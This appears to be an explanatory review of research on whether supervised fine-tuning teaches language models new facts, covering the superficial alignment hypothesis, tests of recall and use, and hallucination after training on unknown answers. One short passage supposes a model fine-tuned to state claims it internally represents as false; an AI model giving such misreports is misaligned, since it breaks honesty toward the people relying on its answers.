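# Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Give Language Models New Factual Knowledge?

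## What would count as adding a fact by fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts through this process rather than having them entered one by one. For example, it learns to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because many texts continue the sentence that way.

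Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes after pretraining and uses far less data. Developers pair prompts with the answers they want and continue training the model on those pairs. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that replies to questions. Researchers disagree about whether SFT can also give the model facts that pretraining did not supply. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because they mean different things by "fine-tuning" and "knowing a fact".

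### Two kinds of further training

Take a question *q* and a target answer *a*. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *KnowTuning*, write the SFT loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|a|} \log P(a_j \mid q, a_{<j})$$

The loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gave to each token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far. The question serves only as context, so errors in predicting its tokens don't add to the loss.

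Suppose the training question is "Who founded the Pellworth Observatory?" and the target answer is "Hanna Dressel", both invented, and that each of her names is one token. If the untrained model gives "Hanna" a probability of 0.01 and then "Dressel" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 5.3. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.98 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.03, which leaves almost nothing to reduce. The loss doesn't measure whether the model can answer other wordings of the question or infer anything from the fact, so any improvement in those abilities is a by-product.

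Continued pretraining, which some authors call unsupervised fine-tuning, keeps the pretraining objective and changes only the texts. For a document *d* the loss covers every token:

$$L_{\text{doc}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|d|} \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t})$$

*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses both losses, each divided by the number of tokens. The two losses train the model to make different predictions. The sentence "Hanna Dressel founded the Pellworth Observatory" trains it to predict the observatory from the founder, and a document that also mentions the two in the opposite order trains it to predict the founder from the observatory as well. The question-and-answer pair trains only the prediction of the founder from the observatory. A drawback of documents is that a sentence may not name the thing it describes. In Jiang and colleagues'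 example, an article about the film *Oppenheimer*, the sentence that names the editor does not mention the film, so the model has to work out from the context what was edited.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which weights change, and it works with either loss. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to each chosen one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, updated all the weights of their model on question-and-answer pairs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used LoRA on machine-written documents with a pretraining-style loss. Both methods are usually called fine-tuning, but only the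 training on question-and-answer pairs is SFT.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) is a mixed case. It trained on complete statements, which look like very short documents, but computed the loss only on the first token of the word to be learned, as SFT would for a one-token answer. So the word "fine-tuning" in a title doesn't reliably indicate how a study trained its models.

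### Four levels of success

After SFT on the Pellworth pair, the question "Has the model learned the fact?" can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

| Level | What the model does | A test for the Pellworth fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | Gives the trained answer to the trained question | "Who founded the Pellworth Observatory?" |
| Recalled | Gives the right answer when the wording is new | "Pellworth Observatory, name of founder:" |
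| Used | Draws on the fact where the question does not ask for it directly | "Which observatory did Hanna Dressel found?" and "In which city was the founder of the Pellworth Observatory born?" |
| Believed | Uses the fact, keeps to it under challenge, and represents it internally as it represents other truths | "Historians credit Otto Ruhl with founding it. Do you stand by your answer?", together with a measurement of the model's internal states |

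The question about the birthplace takes two steps, so it needs a second fact, which the experimenter can teach in the same way ("Where was Hanna Dressel born?", "Trieste"). The reversed question is a borderline case. It concerns the same fact, but the model must produce a name that it saw only inside a question, so it is closer to use than to rewording. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that fine-tuning on "A is B" does not teach "B is A".

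A model can learn to complete a statement of a fact but fail to recall the fact when the prompt is reworded. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model (410 million parameters) on statements about fictional countries, all of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model could then complete "The capital of X is" for 99.5% of the facts tested. It got none right when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", even after four times as much training. It scored 88.5% on "The capital city of X is" and 3.9% on "X's capital is". Recall is therefore a matter of degree, and a study that tests only one rewording could get a score anywhere in this range.

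Jang and colleagues first trained a second copy of the model on different capitals, in five formats, and then gave it the same training on the new ones. This copy answered the "- Capital of X:" prompt correctly 97.7% of the time, so the zero does not mean that the first copy had barely learned the capitals.

There is evidence from SFT itself of a gap between fitting facts and using them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained six models on question-and-answer pairs, then asked questions that chain two of the trained facts, like the one about the founder's birthplace. Depending on the model and subject area, final accuracy was 0.974 to 0.998 on the trained questions but 0.046 to 0.182 on the chained ones. Accuracy was much higher, at 0.774 to 0.982, when the models had to name the entity that two trained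 facts share, but the right answer to those questions is often the same answer the model memorised in training. The comparison between trained and chained questions also skips a step, because it doesn't measure whether the models can recall a single fact in unfamiliar wording. Some of the errors on chained questions may be failures of that kind, and these figures cannot separate them from failures to combine facts.

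Models can also fail at this level with facts from pretraining, so it would be unfair to require perfect use of fine-tuned facts. Mehri and Schütze distinguish active facts, which support further learning, from inert ones, which a model can recall but cannot build on in a given task. They assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent, trained a model to associate Paris with "crab", and checked whether it then gave "crab" for Munich. They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models. Success depended less on whether the model could recall the original facts than on how easily a linear classifier could read them from its internal states. Learning something new by building on an old fact is a special kind of use, and a model that fails at it might still answer two-step questions.

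To believe a claim, a model must use it, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally as true. Slocum and colleagues measure all three as "belief depth". One model they trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used the claim without fully believing it. The model applied the false law when solving physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

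At the other extreme, the model has fitted a fact but can neither recall it in new wordings nor use it. Such a fact is an isolated mapping from the words of one question to the words of one answer. The fictional capitals only partly fit this description, since the model answered some reworded questions correctly. Most of the pessimism about SFT is the view that it produces isolated mappings or something close to them.

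### How researchers check that a fact is new

None of these tests shows that training added anything if the model already had the fact. Researchers have four main ways of checking whether it did, but none can completely rule it out.

**Events after the training cutoff** are one source of facts that a model is unlikely to know already. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training data of the models they tested ended. Jiang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about 2023 for the same reason, but concede that information about a film released that year may have circulated earlier. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that a model's effective cutoff for a given source often differs drastically from the reported one. The discrepancy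 is not universal. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that locates cutoffs by testing models, found a single boundary in late 2024 for Grok-4, where refusals also rose sharply. A model that refuses to discuss recent events may appear to know less about them than it does.

Guessing is the larger problem. With four options, chance is 0.25, but the models tested by Ovadia and colleagues scored between 0.353 and 0.481 before further training, on events that should not have been in their earlier training data. Slocum and colleagues had a similar problem with invented recent events. Most of these denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and many of the denials were already plausible to the model before further training.

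**Invented entities.** *FictionalQA* (2025) uses fictional events because it is hard to count how often a real fact occurs in a training corpus. The Pellworth Observatory avoids the same problem. Gekhman and colleagues considered this approach and rejected it. They argue that if both the subject and the answer are invented, the experiment covers only a small part of the real problem, because a model usually knows something about the subject of a new fact. If the subject is real and the answer is invented, training may overwrite a fact instead of adding one. For example, a model that learns that Hanna Dressel founded the Royal Observatory at Greenwich has to unlearn who really founded it. Mehri and Schütze avoid this by placing their invented facts inside an imaginary novel, so the facts are new but not false. However, the model then learns facts about a novel, and it is not obvious what it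 would mean for the model to believe them.

**Repeated sampling before fine-tuning.** Gekhman and colleagues test whether a model already knows a real fact by asking about it with ten prompts, each containing a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they collect the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per fact. They count a fact as unknown only if every answer is wrong, and sort the rest into three grades of known. The method takes a lot of computation, with more than 15 million model runs for their dataset. To check it, they fine-tuned models on other facts and found that the models answered at most 3.2% of the "unknown" test questions correctly, which suggests that few were known all along. However, of 100 answers that the automatic comparison marked wrong, ten were paraphrases of the right answer or differed from it only in how specific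 they were. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reuses the test to separate two effects of SFT. It uses accuracy on known facts to measure how well the model adapts to the task format, and accuracy on unknown facts to measure whether it acquires new ones.

The sampling has a further weakness that the error rate does not capture. It varies the worked examples but uses only one wording of the question for each type of fact. A change of wording can badly hurt recall, so a model that fails all 170 times might still hold the fact and produce it when prompted differently.

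Dai and colleagues drew their facts from a biomedical and an academic database, with questions such as which protein interacts with MRE11. Before training, their models answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of a sample correctly. This is good evidence that the models could not produce most of these facts, but weaker evidence that the facts were absent from pretraining. Such databases record published research, which the pretraining data may have included, and a model may have partly learned a fact it cannot yet state.

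Repeated sampling seems the most convincing of the four for real-world facts, because it tests the specific model on the specific fact. Invented entities give the strongest guarantee that a fact is new, but those facts are the least realistic.

### Why published answers conflict

The same experiment can support both a yes and a no to the question "Does fine-tuning inject knowledge?" Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models struggle to acquire new facts through SFT, by which they mean that models learn them slowly. After long enough training, their model answered 100% of its training questions correctly, including those about unknown facts. Their test questions concern other facts, so the experiment shows that the model can fit unknown facts but not whether it can recall or use them. Dai and colleagues measured use after the same kind of training and found little of it on a chaining task.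 Citing the first study for "yes" and the second for "no" therefore treats fitting facts and using them as the same question.

Training on documents raises further disagreements. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model until it predicted the documents almost perfectly. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from 9.5% to 27.6%, which can be reported as nearly three times as many correct answers or as failure on more than 70% of the questions. Slocum and colleagues, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each invented claim, often reached the level of belief. Neither result shows what training on a set of question-and-answer pairs would have done. Ovadia and colleagues' paper is often used as evidence against fine-tuning, but they tested only continued pretraining. They relied on earlier work to dismiss instruction tuning (a common form of SFT) as a way to add knowledge.

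Whether a model counts as knowing a fact also depends on the form of the test. Ovadia and colleagues count a model as having some knowledge of a set of questions if it beats chance on multiple choice. By that rule, their models had some knowledge of events after their cutoff even before further training. Multiple choice tests recognition, which is easier than recall, where the model must produce the answer itself. *The Future of Facts* reports that recognition and recall emerge at different points in training.

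The level a fact reaches also affects how to describe a model that confidently states a falsehood. If the model believes the falsehood in the sense above, its answer is a sincere error. But if it has been fine-tuned to give that answer while it internally represents the claim as false or the matter as unknown, the answer is a misreport, and correcting the model's factual knowledge would not by itself make it honest.

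## Does fine-tuning only bring out what pretraining taught?

The view that SFT cannot add facts draws heavily on *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that did not test factual knowledge. The researchers studied how much training it takes to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, and they called this training alignment. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model that receives a question may answer it, repeat it or add further questions, because its training texts contain all of these. According to the hypothesis, alignment mainly teaches the model to answer in a helpful manner.

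If fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running SFT on LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, using only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the others themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant. They gave 300 prompts to the resulting model, LIMA, and to several other systems, then asked crowd workers which answers were better. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003 (all April 2023 versions). LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

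Smaller experiments in the same paper supported the same conclusion. The answers of a 7-billion-parameter model, as graded by ChatGPT, did not improve when it was trained on up to 16 times as many examples from one source. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. A model probably could not learn to converse from 30 examples unless it already had most of the ability.

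However, Zhou and colleagues never tested whether LIMA had learned anything stated in its 1,000 training answers. Their results are good evidence that a little SFT can bring out a lot of what a model knows, but they aren't evidence that SFT can't teach the model new facts.

### Which words change after alignment

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing pretrained models with their aligned versions one token at a time. They gave the aligned model a question and recorded its answer, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token.

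Across 1,000 prompts, the pretrained model ranked the fine-tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. The pretrained model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts. The main comparison used Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards answers people prefer. Two models trained with SFT alone gave similar results.

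Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without further training. Their method, URIAL, places a general instruction and three worked examples before the user's question, adding about 1,000 tokens. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The pretrained Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official SFT version. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 with the prompt also scored slightly higher than its aligned version (4.74 to 4.67), but the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored lower (4.33 to 4.47). Lin and colleagues concede that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require training.

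One example in the URIAL paper suggests that SFT can even make a fact harder for a model to recall. With the URIAL prompt, the pretrained Mistral 7B correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta. The SFT version answered that the name had not changed.

These results fit the hypothesis well, but counting tokens is a poor way to detect a new fact. Suppose SFT taught a model that Hanna Dressel founded the Pellworth Observatory, and the model names her once in a 200-token answer. Her name would account for two tokens, or 1% of the answer, so the average would hardly change even though the model had learned the fact. The comparison also helps the pretrained model a lot, because at every position it continues text that the aligned model wrote.

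### What more training data adds

The strongest objections to the hypothesis concern skills. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran SFT on pretrained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models with increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. They tested mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps, using benchmarks with mostly objective scores in place of preferences. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* approximately as a power law:

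$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the estimates are 19.47 for *a* and 7.66 for *b*. The curve gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09, so returns diminish but continue past the first thousand examples. For coding, the same model gains only about 3% per doubling. The law can't hold indefinitely, since the maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

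Raghavendra and colleagues also found a problem with judging models by preference, as the LIMA study did. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The maths-trained copy solved 46.5% of the GSM8K test problems and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. But when they asked GPT-4o to compare the answers, using the LIMA study's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained copy's 0.24% of the time. A model can therefore win such comparisons on style while being much worse at the task, although the judge did prefer the more accurate model on the multi-step questions.

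Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes by type and found that formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. So the hypothesis seems right about style but too broad about skills. But part of the disagreement is about wording. Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that models learn their knowledge "entirely" in pretraining and that a few examples "saturate" performance. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and claimed only that a few examples could tune a model sufficiently.

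Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers *h*, and a final matrix *W* turns *h* into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in the pretrained Llama-2 except this last step, and trained an added matrix so that the new scores

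$$(W + \Delta W)h$$

would match those of Llama-2-chat as closely as possible. They call whatever this added matrix can capture superficial knowledge, since it changes the choice of words but not the processing that comes before.

The added matrix removed all the toxic and harmful answers in the tests, as full alignment did. It recovered less of full alignment's improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers (78% on average), and GSM8K, a set of maths problems (58%). For example, among the 7-billion-parameter models, the pretrained model solved 3.7% of the GSM8K problems, the version with the added matrix solved 14.0%, and Llama-2-chat solved 23.0%.

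Chen and colleagues attribute the remainder to reasoning and the use of context, relying mainly on individual answers. In one, the model with the added matrix set out a bakery bill step by step, just as Llama-2-chat did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. Llama-2-chat gave the correct total of $694. The error changed only one digit of the total, so it would add very little to a count of changed tokens.

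The last layer may not mark the boundary between style and knowledge. The final matrix of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 contains about 131 million numbers. If *h* is distinctive enough for questions about the Pellworth Observatory, changing the matrix could raise the score of "Hanna" for those questions alone. This isolated mapping would still be a fact that the pretrained model could not produce, stored in the part of the network that Chen and colleagues call superficial. Conversely, their remainder doesn't show that alignment added facts, because neither benchmark tests facts that are new to the model. The remainder also can't be credited to SFT alone, because Llama-2-chat had RLHF as well.

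### Measuring adaptation by program length

By this stage, supporters and critics of the hypothesis defined "superficial" differently. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose a common measure, the amount of information needed to get a model to a given level of performance.

They define a task *T* as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it has access to the model:

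$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Without access to the model, the same definition gives the plain complexity *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub>). A program that solves grade-school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain knowledge of English as well as arithmetic. With access to a pretrained model, a short program might be enough. The restated hypothesis is that many complex tasks of practical interest need only a short program when a pretrained model is available.

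No procedure can find the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore build working programs and measure their length, which gives an upper bound. They count the Python script and any data or weights stored with it, but not the model or standard software libraries. They build the programs in three ways:

- The program contains a compressed prompt, such as a few worked examples, and places it before each question.
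- The program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- The program contains trained weights to add to the model, usually LoRA matrices.

The second method is SFT, with the training data counted as part of the program. Testing many versions of each method gives the best score found for each program length.

Some of the programs are short. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%, and most of those bits were the script. With 151 kilobytes, the same model reached 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a half-kilobyte program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) from 22.63 to 34.43. On IFEval, which checks whether a model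 obeys rules such as avoiding commas, the models needed programs of slightly over a megabyte to reach their best scores.

Reaching a pretrained model's best score can take a much larger program. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 625 kilobytes for its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes for its best on IFEval. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all the model's weights. A program that large amounts to replacing the model, so the upper bound doesn't support the hypothesis in this case.

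After their developers' full post-training, which included SFT, the models scored higher and hardly needed a program. Extra length made little difference beyond about 1.25 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making abilities learned in pretraining easy to access. They note that the post-training data included the training examples for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect. The interpretation also has a more basic problem. Post-training changes the weights, and the program can use whatever the weights now contain. If developers had used post-training to add a million new facts, the program needed to answer questions about those facts would also have shrunk.

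The new definition resolves some of the dispute over skills. Raghavendra and colleagues' power law no longer counts against the hypothesis, because a short program can reach a good score even if the best score requires a much longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that retraining only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, leads to longer programs and lower scores than other ways of adapting a model. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what the output layer can capture.

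This flexibility makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't say how short the program or how high the score must be, and they cannot measure how long the program would be without the model.

### What the hypothesis implies about new facts

If models do learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, the reason may be that they see much more text there. SmolLM3's developers used 8 trillion tokens in its first stage of pretraining and 37.5 billion distinct tokens in post-training, a ratio of about 200 to 1. If both kinds of training taught facts equally well per token, pretraining would still supply more than 99% of them. Developers also tend to choose SFT examples for their style and variety, as Zhou and colleagues did, rather than for new facts. "Almost entirely during pretraining" therefore describes what usually happens under these conditions.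 Testing whether SFT can add a fact requires putting new facts into the SFT answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff of Llama-3 8B, and wrote two questions about each. One asked directly about the event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other needed a second step, such as naming that artist's father (Billy Ray Cyrus). They ran SFT on the direct questions, with target responses that stated the event before giving the answer. For comparison, they continued pretraining on the events alone. They tried both methods on the pretrained model and on a copy that had already been through SFT on multi-step questions about older facts.

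| Model | Training on the events | Direct questions correct | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 8% | 12% |
| Pretrained | Continued pretraining | 35% | 16% |
| Pretrained | SFT | 65% | 37% |
| With earlier multi-step SFT | None | 32% | 27% |
| With earlier multi-step SFT | Continued pretraining | 34% | 39% |
| With earlier multi-step SFT | SFT | 81% | 55% |

The SFT models trained on the direct questions, so the 65% and 81% measure only how well they fitted the facts. The two-step questions are more informative because they test whether the models can use the facts. SFT on the events raised accuracy on the two-step questions by 25 percentage points for the pretrained model and 28 for the other model. These gains are hard to explain if SFT can only bring out what pretraining taught. They are also larger than the gains from continued pretraining, contrary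 to the common assumption that documents are the better way to teach facts. However, SFT had the advantage of also showing the models how to state an event and answer from it.

Raghavendra and colleagues' two-step scores are much higher than Dai and colleagues' scores for chains of two fine-tuned facts. Only one of the facts in Raghavendra's questions has to be new, since a model can know from pretraining who Miley Cyrus's father is.

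This experiment used only 100 questions of each kind, so differences of a few points mean little. Some of the events were also probably not new to the models. The earlier multi-step SFT contained nothing from after the cutoff, yet it raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 32%. Either the model already knew some of these facts and the training brought them out, or it became better at guessing. The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict this kind of rise, but not the further rise from 27% to 55% on the two-step questions.

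The program-length account leads to a more exact conclusion about facts that a model cannot work out from what it already knows. Suppose that a task consists of *N* questions about the founders of different invented observatories, and that an experimenter picks each founder at random from *M* names after pretraining has ended. There are *M<sup>N</sup>* possible lists of answers, and each program can produce only one of them. Since there are fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> programs shorter than *n* bits, most lists need a program of about

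$$N \log_2 M$$

bits or more to get every answer right. A program more than 10 bits shorter than this exists for fewer than one list in 1,000. Access to the pretrained model helps the program to understand the questions, but it can't shorten the list of answers, which doesn't depend on anything in the weights.

Picking out each founder from a million names takes about 20 bits, so a thousand of these facts need about 2.5 kilobytes and a million need 2.5 megabytes. By contrast, half a kilobyte was enough to improve Olmo3's answers to a whole class of maths problems. The information needed for a style also doesn't grow with the number of answers, because the same instruction applies to all of them. This is a reason to expect facts to take more training than style, which experiments on tone and facts can test. It is also consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models are slow to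 fit unknown facts.

Real facts are usually less random than this. The lower the probability a model gives an answer, the more bits of information training has to supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the probability the model gives the text to estimate the compressed size of training examples. For the Pellworth answer, the SFT loss before training converts to about 7.6 bits.

A short program therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. A list of a thousand random founders fits into 2.5 kilobytes, far less than the IFEval programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues count in favour of the hypothesis, yet every fact in it is new. The difference between old and new knowledge is how much the model shortens the program, *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub>) − *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ). This reduction is presumably enormous for grade-school maths, and it is close to zero for the list of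 founders. The restated hypothesis would fail for a very large set of random facts, but this would not refute it, because it concerns many tasks, not all of them.

Nothing in this account prevents SFT from supplying the missing bits, either. The training answers contain them, and a model has far more capacity than a few thousand names require. Recalling a fact in new wordings takes hardly more information than fitting it, because a program could store the list, put the relevant entry in the prompt, and let the model handle the wording. If a model gives the trained answer to the trained question but fails when the question is reworded, it has the information, so the failure must come from how training stored the fact.

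## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on answers it did not know?

People or other models write the answers in fine-tuning datasets, so the answers often contain facts that the trained model lacks. A common conjecture is that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up, because it learns to state facts it has no grounds for. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with SFT on question-and-answer pairs, varying how many of the answers the model already knew.

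The researchers used the pretrained version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model. The facts came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from Wikidata entries, such as "Where was [person] born?". They trained the model on 12 types of question and kept 7 others for a separate test.

### Four grades of knowledge

SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the sampling test from Gekhman and colleagues, grades each fact by which of the ten most-likely answers and 160 random samples are right.

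| Category | Ten most-likely answers | 160 random samples | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

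About a third of the 10,481 main test questions were Unknown, so a model that answered all the others correctly would score only 67%.

Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mixture of question types, but the share of Unknown examples ranged from none to all. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) and measured accuracy after each one. They compared the final model with the model at early stopping, the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of development questions. Early stopping usually came after five to ten epochs.

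### Slow fitting and worse answers elsewhere

At the early-stopping point, the models had fitted most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. By the end of training, they had fitted all the examples.

As the models fitted the unknown examples, they got worse at answering the test questions. Training sets with more unknown examples also had fewer known ones, which might have caused the decline. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples and retrained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unknown examples did much better, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples in the full set. The unknown examples were therefore harmful, mainly after the models had fitted them.

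Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression, using results from every epoch and training mixture:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Accuracy is in percentage points.

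If half of a training set is known and half unknown, and the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones at early stopping, then these fitted examples make up 45% and 5% of the whole set. The equation predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or 39.8%. After 50 epochs, the model has fitted every example, so both shares are 50% and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%. Measured accuracy for this mixture was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The equation underestimates accuracy both times, but its predicted fall of 3.4 points is roughly in line with the measured fall of 4.2.

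The regression accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because successive epochs of the same run are not independent. The regression also can't fully separate the effect of fitting unknown facts from the effect of longer training, so the comparison with the filtered training sets is stronger evidence of harm.

The damage extended to the seven types of question that were absent from training, although the effect was less than half as large as it was for the types included in training. The coefficients for the absent types were 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

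Accuracy fell most when every training example was unknown, from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% after 50 epochs. Wrong answers rose from about 110 to about 1,090 on the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions, all of which the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning. The model may have lost these facts, or it may have kept them but failed to produce them. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucinations and don't try to tell them apart, though the difference affects whether the wrong answers are misreports.

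The best training examples were facts the model only partly knew. Training only on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy at early stopping, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, and accuracy fell only slightly by the end of training. Most of the gain was on other MaybeKnown facts, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. SFT on partly known facts seems to teach a model to produce other facts that it partly knows.

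### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also changed the target to "I don't know" for every unknown example in the half-unknown training set. At early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and declined the rest. It was right on 61.8% of those it answered. After 50 epochs it answered 55.6% of the questions and was still right on 61.8% of those.

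The accuracy is higher partly because it counts only the questions the model answered. Across all the test questions, the model was right on about 36% at early stopping, compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers, and wrong on about 22%, compared with 57%. Relabelling therefore reduces wrong answers much more than correct ones, but it does not teach the model the unknown facts.

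### Whether the taught facts were usable

Gekhman and colleagues removed any training example that shared a subject or an answer with the test set, so the test would measure only what the model already knew. The results are therefore compatible with both a model that could recall and use every new fact it fitted and one that had stored thousands of isolated mappings. Training used only one wording for each type of question, which is a poor way to teach recall.

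Early stopping is also a remedy only for developers who don't want the model to learn the new facts, because it avoids the damage by ending training before the model has fitted most of them. The experiment shows that the model fits new facts slowly and that fitting them has a harmful side effect, but it doesn't show that SFT fails to inject knowledge.

### The same damage in other models

Categorising the facts took so much computation that Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports SFT experiments on three more: two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each model trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and was tested on other HighlyKnown facts. In all three, accuracy on the test facts peaked and then fell as the model fitted the unknown facts. The smallest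 model's accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points, with no such fall when it trained on known facts alone.

The same paper gives good evidence that a model can fit new facts with less damage than this. The method, self-distillation, first trains the model for one epoch on known facts and keeps a frozen copy of the result. Training then continues on the full mixture, with an extra loss term that penalises differences between the model's output probabilities and those of the frozen copy. With this penalty, accuracy on the test facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model fitted nearly as many unknown facts as it did without the penalty (the difference was under 1.5 points). The unknown facts were tested with the same questions used in training, so this result still measures only fitting.

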